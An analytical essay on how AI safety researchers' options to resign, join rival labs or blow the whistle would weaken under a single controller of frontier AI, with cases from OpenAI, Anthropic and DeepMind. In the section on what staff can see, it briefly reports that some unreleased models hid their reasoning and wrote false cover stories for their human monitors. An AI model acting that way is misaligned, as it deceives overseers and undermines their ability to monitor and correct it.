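# Whistleblowing and resignation by AI safety staff when one actor controls frontier AI

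## The options of safety staff and what a single controller means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies and public bodies that train them, called frontier labs, employ safety staff to study, test or reduce the dangers of those models. Some of these staff come to think that their employer is building something dangerous. If they cannot persuade management, they can currently resign, join a rival lab or warn people outside. One argument in AI governance is that these options depend on having several employers and on laws that protect people who speak out. On this view, if one company or government controlled frontier AI, its researchers' objections would count for much less.

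### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for the problem comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examined how people respond when a firm, a membership organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, as when a customer buys elsewhere, a worker quits or a citizen emigrates. Or they can stay and try to change things by objecting, which he called voice, and which ranges "from faint grumbling to violent protest". A person can exit alone, and the organisation loses a customer or a worker, but its managers have to guess why. Voice tells them the reasons, but it takes more effort and is often more unpleasant. Leaving also ends a person's complicity in what the group does, as the Tufts University summary *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* mentions. For someone who thinks the work could kill people, that may be reason enough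 to go, whether or not leaving changes anything.

Loyalty, the attachment that keeps people in an organisation and arguing when they could leave, is the weakest of the three concepts. The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that it was an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could use to explain almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that exit and voice are separate choices, not really alternatives, so a person can speak out when leaving or stay and say nothing.

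Hirschman thought that exit often weakens voice. One of his examples was a declining state school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have pointed out what had gone wrong. It has no financial reason to win them back, so it stays bad. Hirschman suggested that a "tight monopoly" might be preferable in such a case, because parents with nowhere else to go would have to stay and complain. Similarly, he remarked that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile and so had fewer critics at home. He later allowed that exit and voice could also reinforce each other, as in East Germany in 1989, when growing emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

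The argument about single control faces a difficulty if safety researchers are like the parents. The people who leave a lab over safety are among those best able to say what is wrong with it, and its managers may be glad to hear less criticism. If single control left these people with nowhere else to go, dissent inside the lab might become stronger.

But employees differ somewhat from parents and customers. An employee who quits gives up a salary for something uncertain, while a customer gives up little by changing brands. An employee who complains does so in front of people with power over her career. They may take the complaint for disloyalty, and then loyal employees learn to keep quiet. So researchers who cannot leave will not necessarily speak up instead.

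### Resigning, joining a rival, warning outsiders

Resigning is the simplest form of exit. The lab has to replace the researcher, and people outside may infer that something is wrong. The researcher loses pay, perhaps shares, and access to the lab's models and test results, so her knowledge begins to go out of date as soon as she leaves.

Joining a rival does more, because the old employer loses a researcher and a competitor gains one. The researcher also keeps working at the frontier, so her knowledge stays current. Economists would say she has a good outside option, meaning the best position she could get by leaving her employer. Of the options available to safety staff, this one most plainly requires a second frontier lab.

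Warning a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public is a form of voice directed outside the organization. A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Whistleblowers can report while employed or after leaving, under their own names or anonymously. The employer may retaliate with dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment. The law forbids retaliation for only some reports, called protected disclosures, and contracts can silence people whom the law leaves free to talk. Current and former lab employees complained about such contracts in their 2024 "right to warn" letter.

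People combine these options. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned in public that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the researcher also claimed some developers believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Others had left AI labs with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) observed that this case differed because key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. One person used exit and voice together, and several others used voice while keeping their jobs. That looks more like East Germany in 1989 than like the declining school, though it is a single case.

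### The frontier labs in late 2026 and what their staff can see

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead the field at the end of 2026. Some observers name fewer leaders, and not always the same ones. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" coming under pressure from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Two of these, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same coding tasks. In mid-November, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 headed the overall ranking on Arena, a site where users vote between models without knowing which is which. The highest-placed Chinese model on Arena's separate table for front-end coding, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report on the week's rankings by the Chinese financial site 金融界. In December, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic,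 2026) argued that Anthropic's stock-market listing had left OpenAI in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last). These judgements don't contradict one another, because they rest on different evidence (commercial use, users' votes and access to capital), but they suggest that no company's lead is secure yet.

A researcher who wants to leave one of the leading labs therefore has one or two other possible employers at the frontier and some more slightly behind it. That is already close to monopsony, a labour market in which one employer, or very few, can set terms because workers have few alternatives. Hirschman was especially pessimistic about markets with only a few competitors. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, a driver who switches between them does nothing to fix the defect they share. Similarly, a researcher who leaves a lab because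 it trains models faster than it can make them safe achieves little by joining a rival that does the same. Any estimate of what researchers would lose under a single controller has to take into account how limited their options already are.

Safety staff are worth listening to mainly because they can examine models that nobody outside can. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning, or wrote out a false "cover story" for the humans monitoring them. Tests of the public models would reveal little of this. According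 to the same sources, staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

Outsiders do learn something about unreleased models from what the models do. Mills mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But outsiders learn of such things after they happen, and if the labs keep their strongest models in-house, the gap between what staff know and what anyone else can check will widen.

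Mills's sources were anonymous and chose to talk to a reporter, so their accounts don't show what share of their colleagues agree with them. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. The worried employees may be wrong about how bad things are, but the argument about single control depends only on their being in a position to notice trouble before others can.

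Open criticism is also easier in some places than in others. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and in doing so quoted an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Because the alignment lead was agreeing with the chief executive, the statement is only a weak test of whether the company tolerates dissent.

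### Four forms of single control

A single controller is one company, government or coordinated group that decides who may work on frontier AI and on what terms. The definition depends on who controls the jobs rather than how many companies exist. At least four arrangements would meet it.

One company could get so far ahead that the others stop being frontier labs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to centralise the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), discusses two ways this might happen. Training might become too expensive for more than one project. Or the leader might automate its own AI research, use the resulting models to build better ones, and gain a lead that nobody could challenge. Forethought regards neither as inevitable. On cost, if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it,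 two projects can split the revenue equally and both still cover their costs. If one company did win, a dissenter could still find work in AI elsewhere, but not on the models that worried her. Courts, regulators and newspapers would formally be as independent of her employer as before, though the company might be much more powerful.

Alternatively, a government could absorb the labs into its own project, most likely on grounds of national security. The state would then be the employer, so the officials who would ordinarily receive a complaint would belong to the government whose project it concerned. Secrecy rules might also cover the evidence. Forethought expects AGI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are, but more closely if there are fewer, since the government's attention is limited and there is only one president. It also expects a single project to leave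 fewer outsiders with both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A rival's safety team, for example, would have the expertise and a commercial incentive.

Several companies under one government's direction can also amount to a single controller, though less obviously. Forethought lists defence contracting and public-private partnerships among the ways a government can be heavily involved without setting up a single project. That distinction is reasonable as long as the companies choose their own staff. But if every frontier job requires a security clearance that the government can withdraw, one government decision can bar a researcher from all of the companies.

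The remaining form is an agreement among companies not to hire one another's staff, or just not to hire people who have made trouble. It needs neither a dominant company nor a government, and an informal understanding between a few chief executives would be enough. The companies might still compete fiercely for customers, so the public would see no change in the industry, but an objector at one of them could not move to another. In this case, at least, the authorities stay independent, and they may have grounds to step in because such agreements can break competition law.

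Forethought's note concerns Western projects, and a Western monopoly would leave the Chinese labs in existence. Those labs seem unlikely to be a realistic next job for someone who has just quit an American government project. A single project would mean less racing between companies but more concentrated power, and whether that would be better or worse overall is a separate question.

### The argument in premises

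Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. People inside a frontier lab see its dangers before outsiders do.
2. Their objections count because their leaving hurts the employer, because what they say informs outsiders, or because the law protects them when they speak.
3. Each of these needs a party independent of the employer: another lab that would hire them, an audience able to act on a warning, or a court that will enforce the protection.
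4. A single controller removes or weakens that party.
5. Therefore, under a single controller, the objections of safety staff count for less.

The problem is premise 2. The argument works only if the premise lists more or less every way that objections can have force. If they also have force in some other way, a single controller might leave that force intact or even add to it. For example, a manager who hears good evidence that a model is dangerous may simply accept it, since the danger would affect managers too. Objections might also gain force when people cannot leave. Hirschman thought that an organisation in that position is under pressure to build channels for hearing complaints, and that its members have more reason to fight. A defender of the argument can answer that managers listen harder to someone who could leave. That may well be true, but this claim about how organisations behave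 needs evidence.

Premise 4 is vague because "removes or weakens" covers very different cases. A company far ahead of its competitors removes the rival employer but may leave the courts untouched, while a government project could compromise both. Even then, the country might still have an opposition party and a free press. So the premises don't show that dissent would be powerless, only that it would be weaker than it is now. How much weaker depends on how useful the three options are today, when someone at a leading lab has only one or two alternative employers at the frontier.

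The discussion of what outsiders can learn from a resignation returns to premise 1. The sections on rival employers, resignations, contracts and the law cover the routes in premise 2 one at a time. The evidence on job alternatives and retaliation bears on premise 3. The sections on control by one company or government and on safeguards inside a single project examine whether premise 4 holds.

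## How the option of joining a rival gives staff leverage

A researcher who could join a competitor can ask more of her employer than one who could not. Two inequalities describe this bargain. They leave out many factors, such as her colleagues, her reputation and the possibility that she is wrong about the danger, but they show which quantities would change if the competitor disappeared.

### When a researcher leaves and when her employer gives way

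Let W be the researcher's present pay and O the pay in the best job she could get elsewhere. S is the cost of switching, which includes forfeited shares and any months she has to spend away from the work. D is the cost to her conscience of staying, measured as the pay rise that would just make up for doing work she thinks is dangerous. She leaves if

O − S > W − D

Her employer has a different calculation to make. Let q be the chance that she leaves if the lab refuses her request, V the value of the work it would lose, and G the gain to the rival that hires her, which the lab counts as a loss because the two compete. C is the cost of the concession she wants, such as delaying a release for more testing. The employer gives way if

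q(V + G) > C

In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, the researcher earns W = 1.0 and could earn O = 0.9 at a rival, with S = 0.1 and D = 0.3. Leaving is worth 0.8 to her and staying is worth 0.7, so she leaves. Any D above 0.2 would be enough to make her leave. If the best job elsewhere pays only 0.2, perhaps at a university, she leaves only if D exceeds 0.9, meaning she minds the work more than she values nine-tenths of her salary.

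Suppose an employee has a 50% chance of leaving for a rival if the lab refuses her demand (q = 0.5). The lab would lose 10 from her absence (V) and another 10 from the rival's gain (G), so its expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 10. Conceding would mean a loss of only 8 (C), so the lab concedes. Now suppose there is no rival, so that q falls to 0.1 and G to 0. The expected loss from refusing is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 8, so the lab refuses. The largest concession she could win has fallen from 10 to 1.

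The two values of q fit the first inequality. Managers can't observe D, so they must guess how many of their staff mind enough to leave. If they think that half have a D above 0.2 and a tenth have a D above 0.9, they will put q at 0.5 with a rival and 0.1 without one. Losing the rival therefore makes the researcher's threat less believable and reduces the damage she would do by carrying it out. Either change alone would defeat her in this example. The managers' expected loss from refusing her is 5 if q stays at 0.5 but no rival gains, and 2 if the rival's gain stays at 10 but q falls to 0.1.

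Even when the rival exists, the employer could raise her pay instead of agreeing to extra testing. At W = 1.2 staying is worth 0.9 to her, so she stays, and the lab has spent 0.2 to avoid testing that would have cost 8. An outside option gives a researcher bargaining power in general, and the cheapest thing for the employer to offer in return is usually money. A rise works less well on people with a very high D. It also gets expensive if the lab has to match it for everyone, since fifty rises of 0.2 cost 10, which is more than the extra testing.

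Staff can also make up for the lack of a rival by acting together. If nine researchers would each impose an expected loss of 1 on the lab by leaving, together they would impose 9, which is more than the 8 the lab would lose by conceding. The combined loss is probably larger than 9, because a lab can cover for one absent team member much more easily than for the whole team. But nine people whose next-best job pays 0.2 will find it hard to trust one another to walk out.

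A V of 10 may be too high for safety staff, because the case for a high V rests on the scarcity of people who build models. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, quotes a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers were getting packages of $5 million or more a year. The essay infers that AI staff may be "the most powerful workforce in modern history", but admits that executives control the training budgets and that other people replace those who resign. A safety researcher whose findings delay releases may be worth much less to a commercially minded manager. If V and G were 2 each, the lab would refuse a concession costing 8 even if it were certain she would leave. V will also fall for everyone if models take over more of the research.

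Pay works in a similar way in monopsony theory. Suppose a firm's workforce shrinks by ε per cent when it cuts pay by one per cent. The wage that maximises its profit is then ε/(1 + ε) times what an additional worker brings in. If ε is 9, because workers can easily go elsewhere, they get 90 per cent of that amount, and if ε is 1 they get half. Tolerating awkward employees is also a burden on a lab, and it can tolerate less from staff who have nowhere else to go.

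A single controller would still do better to pay the researcher well if it wanted her to stay and keep quiet. With no rival to join, she would leave at any D above 0.9 if she were paid 1.0, but at any D above 0.4 if her pay were cut to 0.5.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The clearest example of this leverage involved almost the whole staff of one lab, though their demand was not about safety. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors voted 4–0, relying partly on a report about Altman that one of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had prepared for the others. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of making OpenAI a poor place to develop AGI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

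Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, began setting up an alternative employer within a day. Court documents that GeekWire examined show that its lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary by Saturday evening. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned. Spread over 770 employees, that is about $32 million each. On Sunday Microsoft publicly committed to hiring Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and any other OpenAI staff who wanted to come.

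OpenAI staff then signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Just over 500 had signed when Fortune (2023) quoted the letter's claim that "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". By the end of Monday 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, though he still sat on the board that the letter condemned. The chief executive of Salesforce also offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and the founder of the AI start-up Inflection invited them to "come run with us".

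At first the directors held out and prepared to see whether staff would really leave. Late on Tuesday the company announced Altman's return. He wrote in a message to staff, which OpenAI published, that the company had lost no employees and that Microsoft had been ready to welcome everyone if the effort failed. Of the four directors who had voted to fire him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer.

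In the model's terms, Microsoft had raised O to about the level of W and removed most of S. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. She also said that the offer changed the board's calculation about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever said he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Both were speaking two and a half years later and had reputations to protect, but their accounts agree about what decided the matter.

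The threat may have been weaker than it looked. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report in which current and former employees described little enthusiasm for Microsoft. They thought it bureaucratic, and they stood to lose the chance to cash in some of their stock options at a recent valuation of $86 billion. Their reluctance may not have reduced their leverage much, because an employer acts on its own estimate of q, and the directors could not test theirs without risking the company. Staff may also have signed because they had a financial interest in getting the old OpenAI back.

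The episode shows that staff with another job available can overrule a board, but not that they will do so for the sake of safety. They used their power to restore a chief executive whom the directors had removed partly over safety. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who vetted candidates for the new board, testified that he had proposed mostly general business leaders and "didn't think the challenge was safety".

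Microsoft was also an unusual rival because it already held a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. Nadella feared that otherwise they would go to his competitors. Microsoft was not one of the leading labs, but it had the money, hardware and rights to become one quickly. Staff may therefore have leverage without a second frontier lab, as long as another organisation is able to build one. However, a single controller would have every reason not to license its technology to such an organisation.

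### Jan Leike and the founding of Anthropic

Jan Leike's departure is closer to the example. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike announced on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic, and OpenAI formed a new safety team the same day, according to Bloomberg News' *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024).

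Jan Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after leaving OpenAI, according to Quartz. He said he would "continue the superalignment mission" by working on scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people can't easily check), weak-to-strong generalisation (using a weaker model to train a stronger one) and the automation of alignment research. He gave up very little by moving, because he lost little time and could continue his research programme with a frontier lab's models. If one actor controlled all frontier AI, a researcher who left it would lose at least the access to frontier models.

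It is hard to show that Leike influenced OpenAI. The company may have set up the new safety team because of the criticism, or it may have needed one anyway after dissolving the old one. If it offered him anything to stay, the offer didn't keep him. A credible threat to leave gives staff leverage only if the employer would rather meet their demands than lose them, and OpenAI's managers may have judged that giving Leike what he wanted would be worse for the company than losing him.

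They may also have underestimated G. Fortune (2024) suggested that growing mistrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic and others to attract researchers. If people choose employers partly for their reputation for safety, a well-known safety researcher who joins a rival may draw others there too. That would give safety staff, mainly the famous ones, more leverage than their commercial value implies.

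Former OpenAI employees, among them the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Brookings notes that some people who left OpenAI to start companies said they wanted to build AI that reflected different values on safety, and argues that such companies put pressure on their founders' former employers. The model treats the outside option, O, as something the market supplies, but Anthropic's founders created their own. Their exit also made leaving easier for later staff such as Leike, whose outside option by 2024 was Anthropic.

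Not everyone can leave to found a rival. Founders need investors, computers and colleagues willing to join them, and a controller that could deny them any of these would prevent them from starting one. Whether another competitor makes the world safer is a separate question, and the objection that departures create rivals belongs in the discussion of single control.

### Pay and movement between labs in 2025 and 2026

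*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 60 per cent went to three competitors: 25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Some of the best-known researchers also moved. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

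DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. These ratios mean that most of these researchers can find an employer that is hiring. They are a poor measure of contentment, though, because a lab growing very fast will have a high ratio even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. Anthropic's research and engineering staff, for example, has grown by about 152 per cent a year.

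Zeki's regional figures bear more directly on monopsony. DeepMind accounted for 49 per cent of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. A European researcher who fell out with DeepMind would therefore have lost access to about half of these jobs in 2022, but less than a fifth four years later.

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people leave because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet gone public. The reasons they gave did not include danger. This fits the example with the pay rise, since in a market this competitive most people use their bargaining power to get better pay and positions.

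The same article covers a dispute more closely related to safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers. The rules made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for research-minded staff. DeepMind adopted them while competitors were bidding for those people, evidently because it thought giving away its techniques would do it more harm than becoming less attractive to researchers.

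None of these figures, including Brookings' pay figures, separates out safety staff. Zeki sorts people by job title, and a safety researcher usually has the same title as other researchers, such as "research scientist" or "member of technical staff". Safety researchers may have fewer suitable employers than other staff, because somebody who thinks a whole group of labs is reckless won't work for any of them, however much they pay. They may also have more, because some would happily take a large pay cut to work for a charity or a government institute. They would have that option even if there were only one frontier lab, provided that the lab or the government let outsiders study the lab's models.

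### Non-competes and paid leave

Even when several labs are hiring, a contract can keep a researcher from moving between them, usually through a non-compete clause, which forbids an employee to join or start a competing business for some period after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since the nineteenth century. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a dispute like Leike's tends to arise in one of the easiest places in the world to change employers.

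Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, is stricter on employees. Under English law a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. But the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) points out that employees often obey clauses that a court would strike down. In one survey, about half of respondents thought their employer was likely to enforce its clause, and the loser in court generally pays the winner's costs. Around 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, including over 40 per cent of those earning £100,000 or more, and the clauses typically last about six months. The department also cites a 2019 study in which stronger enforcement kept people with their current employers, especially in knowledge-intensive occupations, and a 2021 study in which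 it cut earnings by up to 4 per cent.

At DeepMind the restrictions apparently went further. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes clauses that kept staff, especially those working on Gemini, from joining competitors for months. Some senior researchers faced a full year of "garden leave", during which the employer keeps paying them but they may not work for anyone else. One former employee asked who would want to sign someone who couldn't start for a year, adding, "That's forever in AI." The account rests on press reports and former employees, so it doesn't show how many contracts contained such terms.

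A frontier researcher who must wait a year on full pay loses a year of work, though most workers would find the terms generous. Suppose this loss raises S from 0.1 to 0.5. The researcher in the example now stays, since leaving is worth 0.4 to her and staying is worth 0.7. Her knowledge also ages, so the rival gains less. If G drops from 10 to 5, the employer loses 7.5 by refusing her request, even with q still at 0.5, and no longer grants it. Still, Zeki's figures show that many DeepMind staff move to other labs. Some of them work in California, and others presumably wait.

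British policy on non-competes may change. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind employees, published an open letter in which twenty founders called for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). In October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that some companies had gone "too far" and promised legislation (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law*). The autumn Budget then gave employers little clarity about the legislation, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

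In February 2026 the CMA, Britain's competition authority, endorsed a ban on non-compete clauses below a salary threshold and a time limit on them above it. Frontier researchers would be above almost any threshold, so they would get only the time limit. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to replace the clauses with longer gardening leave. The Department for Business and Trade counts that as a possible benefit to workers because they would be paid, but it would not help a safety researcher who wants to keep her access to frontier models. Burnham's AI minister has said that the government will also look at long notice periods, and reforming those would be more useful to her.

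A ban could have a drawback for safety staff. The department warns that some employers might respond by restricting information inside the company. If a lab let fewer people see its unreleased models to protect its secrets, safety researchers could leave more easily under the ban but would know less when they did.

### No-hire agreements

California's ban on non-compete agreements did not stop Silicon Valley companies from restricting employees' movement by other means. In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of companies not to "cold call" each other's employees, meaning to approach people who had not applied for a job. The companies settled at once and promised to stop. Lucasfilm settled a similar suit that December. Lucasfilm and Pixar had also agreed to tell each other when they offered a job to the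 other's staff, and not to raise the offer if the employee's current company countered with a better one.

These no-poaching arrangements needed no contract with the employees and very little paperwork. In 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, complained to Google's, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter. Around 64,000 employees later joined a class action over the arrangements. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. In 2015 a judge approved a $415 million settlement with the other four companies, having earlier rejected $324.5 million as too little. The settlements total about $6,800 per employee before legal fees.

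An agreement not to cold call leaves people free to apply for jobs. But many employees learn what they could earn elsewhere only when a recruiter calls, so the agreement lowers their estimate of O without their knowing why. Frontier labs would find such an agreement easier to arrange than the companies of the 2000s did, because there are fewer labs. An agreement covering only safety staff would affect so few people that it might go unnoticed for a long time. Competition law forbids these agreements, and the engineers did get some money, but most got it about ten years after the companies began making the agreements. That would be far too late for a researcher who wanted to stop a release.

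## What a resignation tells the outside world

Outsiders may learn from a resignation even if the employer concedes nothing. Regulators, legislators and journalists can't examine a lab's unreleased models, but they can see that someone who could examine them has given up a well-paid job and is calling the work dangerous. How much they should conclude depends on how much she lost by leaving, how specific her claims are, and whether anyone else in a position to know agrees.

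### Costly signals

Outsiders learn little about someone who merely says that AI is dangerous, because saying so requires no sacrifice. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is burdensome enough that people would seldom take it unless what it suggests about them were true. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 with the example of education. Employers could use a degree to identify able people, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able students had more trouble completing it.

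A resignation suggests that the researcher sincerely objects, and outsiders have more reason to believe this when she has no rival lab to go to. Suppose a colleague has no objection (D = 0) but would enjoy the publicity of a dramatic exit, which is worth F to him. With the figures used earlier (pay of 1.0, a rival offering 0.9 and a switching cost of 0.1), he leaves if F is above 0.2. If there is no rival and his best alternative pays 0.2, he leaves only if F is above 0.9, and hardly anyone values publicity at nine-tenths of a frontier researcher's salary.

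But a sincere person can be wrong. A researcher who has misread a test result may object to the work as strongly, and give up as much by resigning, as one who has read it correctly. Outsiders therefore need more than her sincerity to conclude that the danger is real. A specific claim helps because other people can check it without sharing her judgement. Corroboration helps most when it comes from people who have their own access to the models and something to lose by agreeing with her.

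### OpenAI in 2024

Sutskever and Leike both resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and outsiders could learn much more from Leike's resignation. Sutskever gave up one of the most senior scientific jobs in the field, but by the following January he still had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety (Nolan, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, 2025). He had also taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman, which would have made it awkward to stay whatever he thought of the models. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. Reporters could check part of the background. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, cites a Fortune report that the Superalignment team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it, which would be worth knowing even if Leike were wrong about superintelligence.

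Less famous people were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that those who left had not coordinated and were "sort of individually giving up". If so, their departures are better evidence than a walkout of the same size, because each person made a separate judgement. Kokotajlo suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. John Schulman, a co-founder, went to Anthropic in August and moved again in February 2025, to a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work, left in November and joined the same start-up. Their moves look at least as much like ordinary career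 changes as signs of alarm.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October after more than six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and said that constraints on what he could publish were one reason he left. Kokotajlo had already complained of a "chilling effect" on research into AI risk and of the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff over publications. The two left six months apart and made much the same specific complaint. They may have discussed it with each other, but both had seen first-hand how the company treated its researchers, and the complaint did not depend on their being right about when AGI would arrive.

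OpenAI changed its safety organisation in these months. In May it set up a safety and security committee that included Altman. In August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board, and in September Kolter became the committee's chair and Altman left it. The committee reviews Altman's decisions as chief executive, so it is more independent without him. US senators had written to Altman in the summer about "emerging safety concerns". The resignations may have prompted the senators to write, and their letter may have prompted the changes, but nobody has shown either link.

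Other changes went the opposite way. OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team as well as Leike's, and by April 2025 only two staff members from the original committee still had the same or similar roles. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson said that this description was not "very fair" and that the company's safety practices were still very rigorous. The resignations of 2024 did not visibly make OpenAI's models safer.

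Outsiders who counted only resignations would have missed some important departures from safety roles. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to research on AI reasoning and did not announce the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person there in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, and the public learned of it about three weeks later from his LinkedIn page. Candela said he wanted to build things again after years in management. Both men stayed at the company, so their moves did not look like protests and may not have been.

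Steven Adler, a safety lead who had spent four years at OpenAI, left late in 2024 and announced it on 27 January 2025. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment, meaning keeping AI working towards human goals. He was criticising the race between labs and between countries, and he admitted that a lab that wanted to be responsible might still have to speed up because others cut corners. This is a sincere opinion from a well-placed person, but outsiders can check little of it. On the day of Adler's announcement, Altman said he would bring forward some releases in response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap model had just alarmed American investors. The timing does not show that Adler's warning made OpenAI speed up, and if OpenAI had slowed down instead, the timing alone would not have shown that he caused it.

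Adler was more useful a few months later, when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. He welcomed the update but pointed out that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky fields such as biological engineering. Anyone could compare the two versions of the framework, but it took someone who knew the subject to notice the omission.

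### Sharma and Hitzig in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote about several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* mentions that he planned to study poetry. He was evidently not leaving for money. But he referred to Anthropic only vaguely, so outsiders could not tell what the company had done wrong, if anything. Anthropic thanked him and told CNN that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

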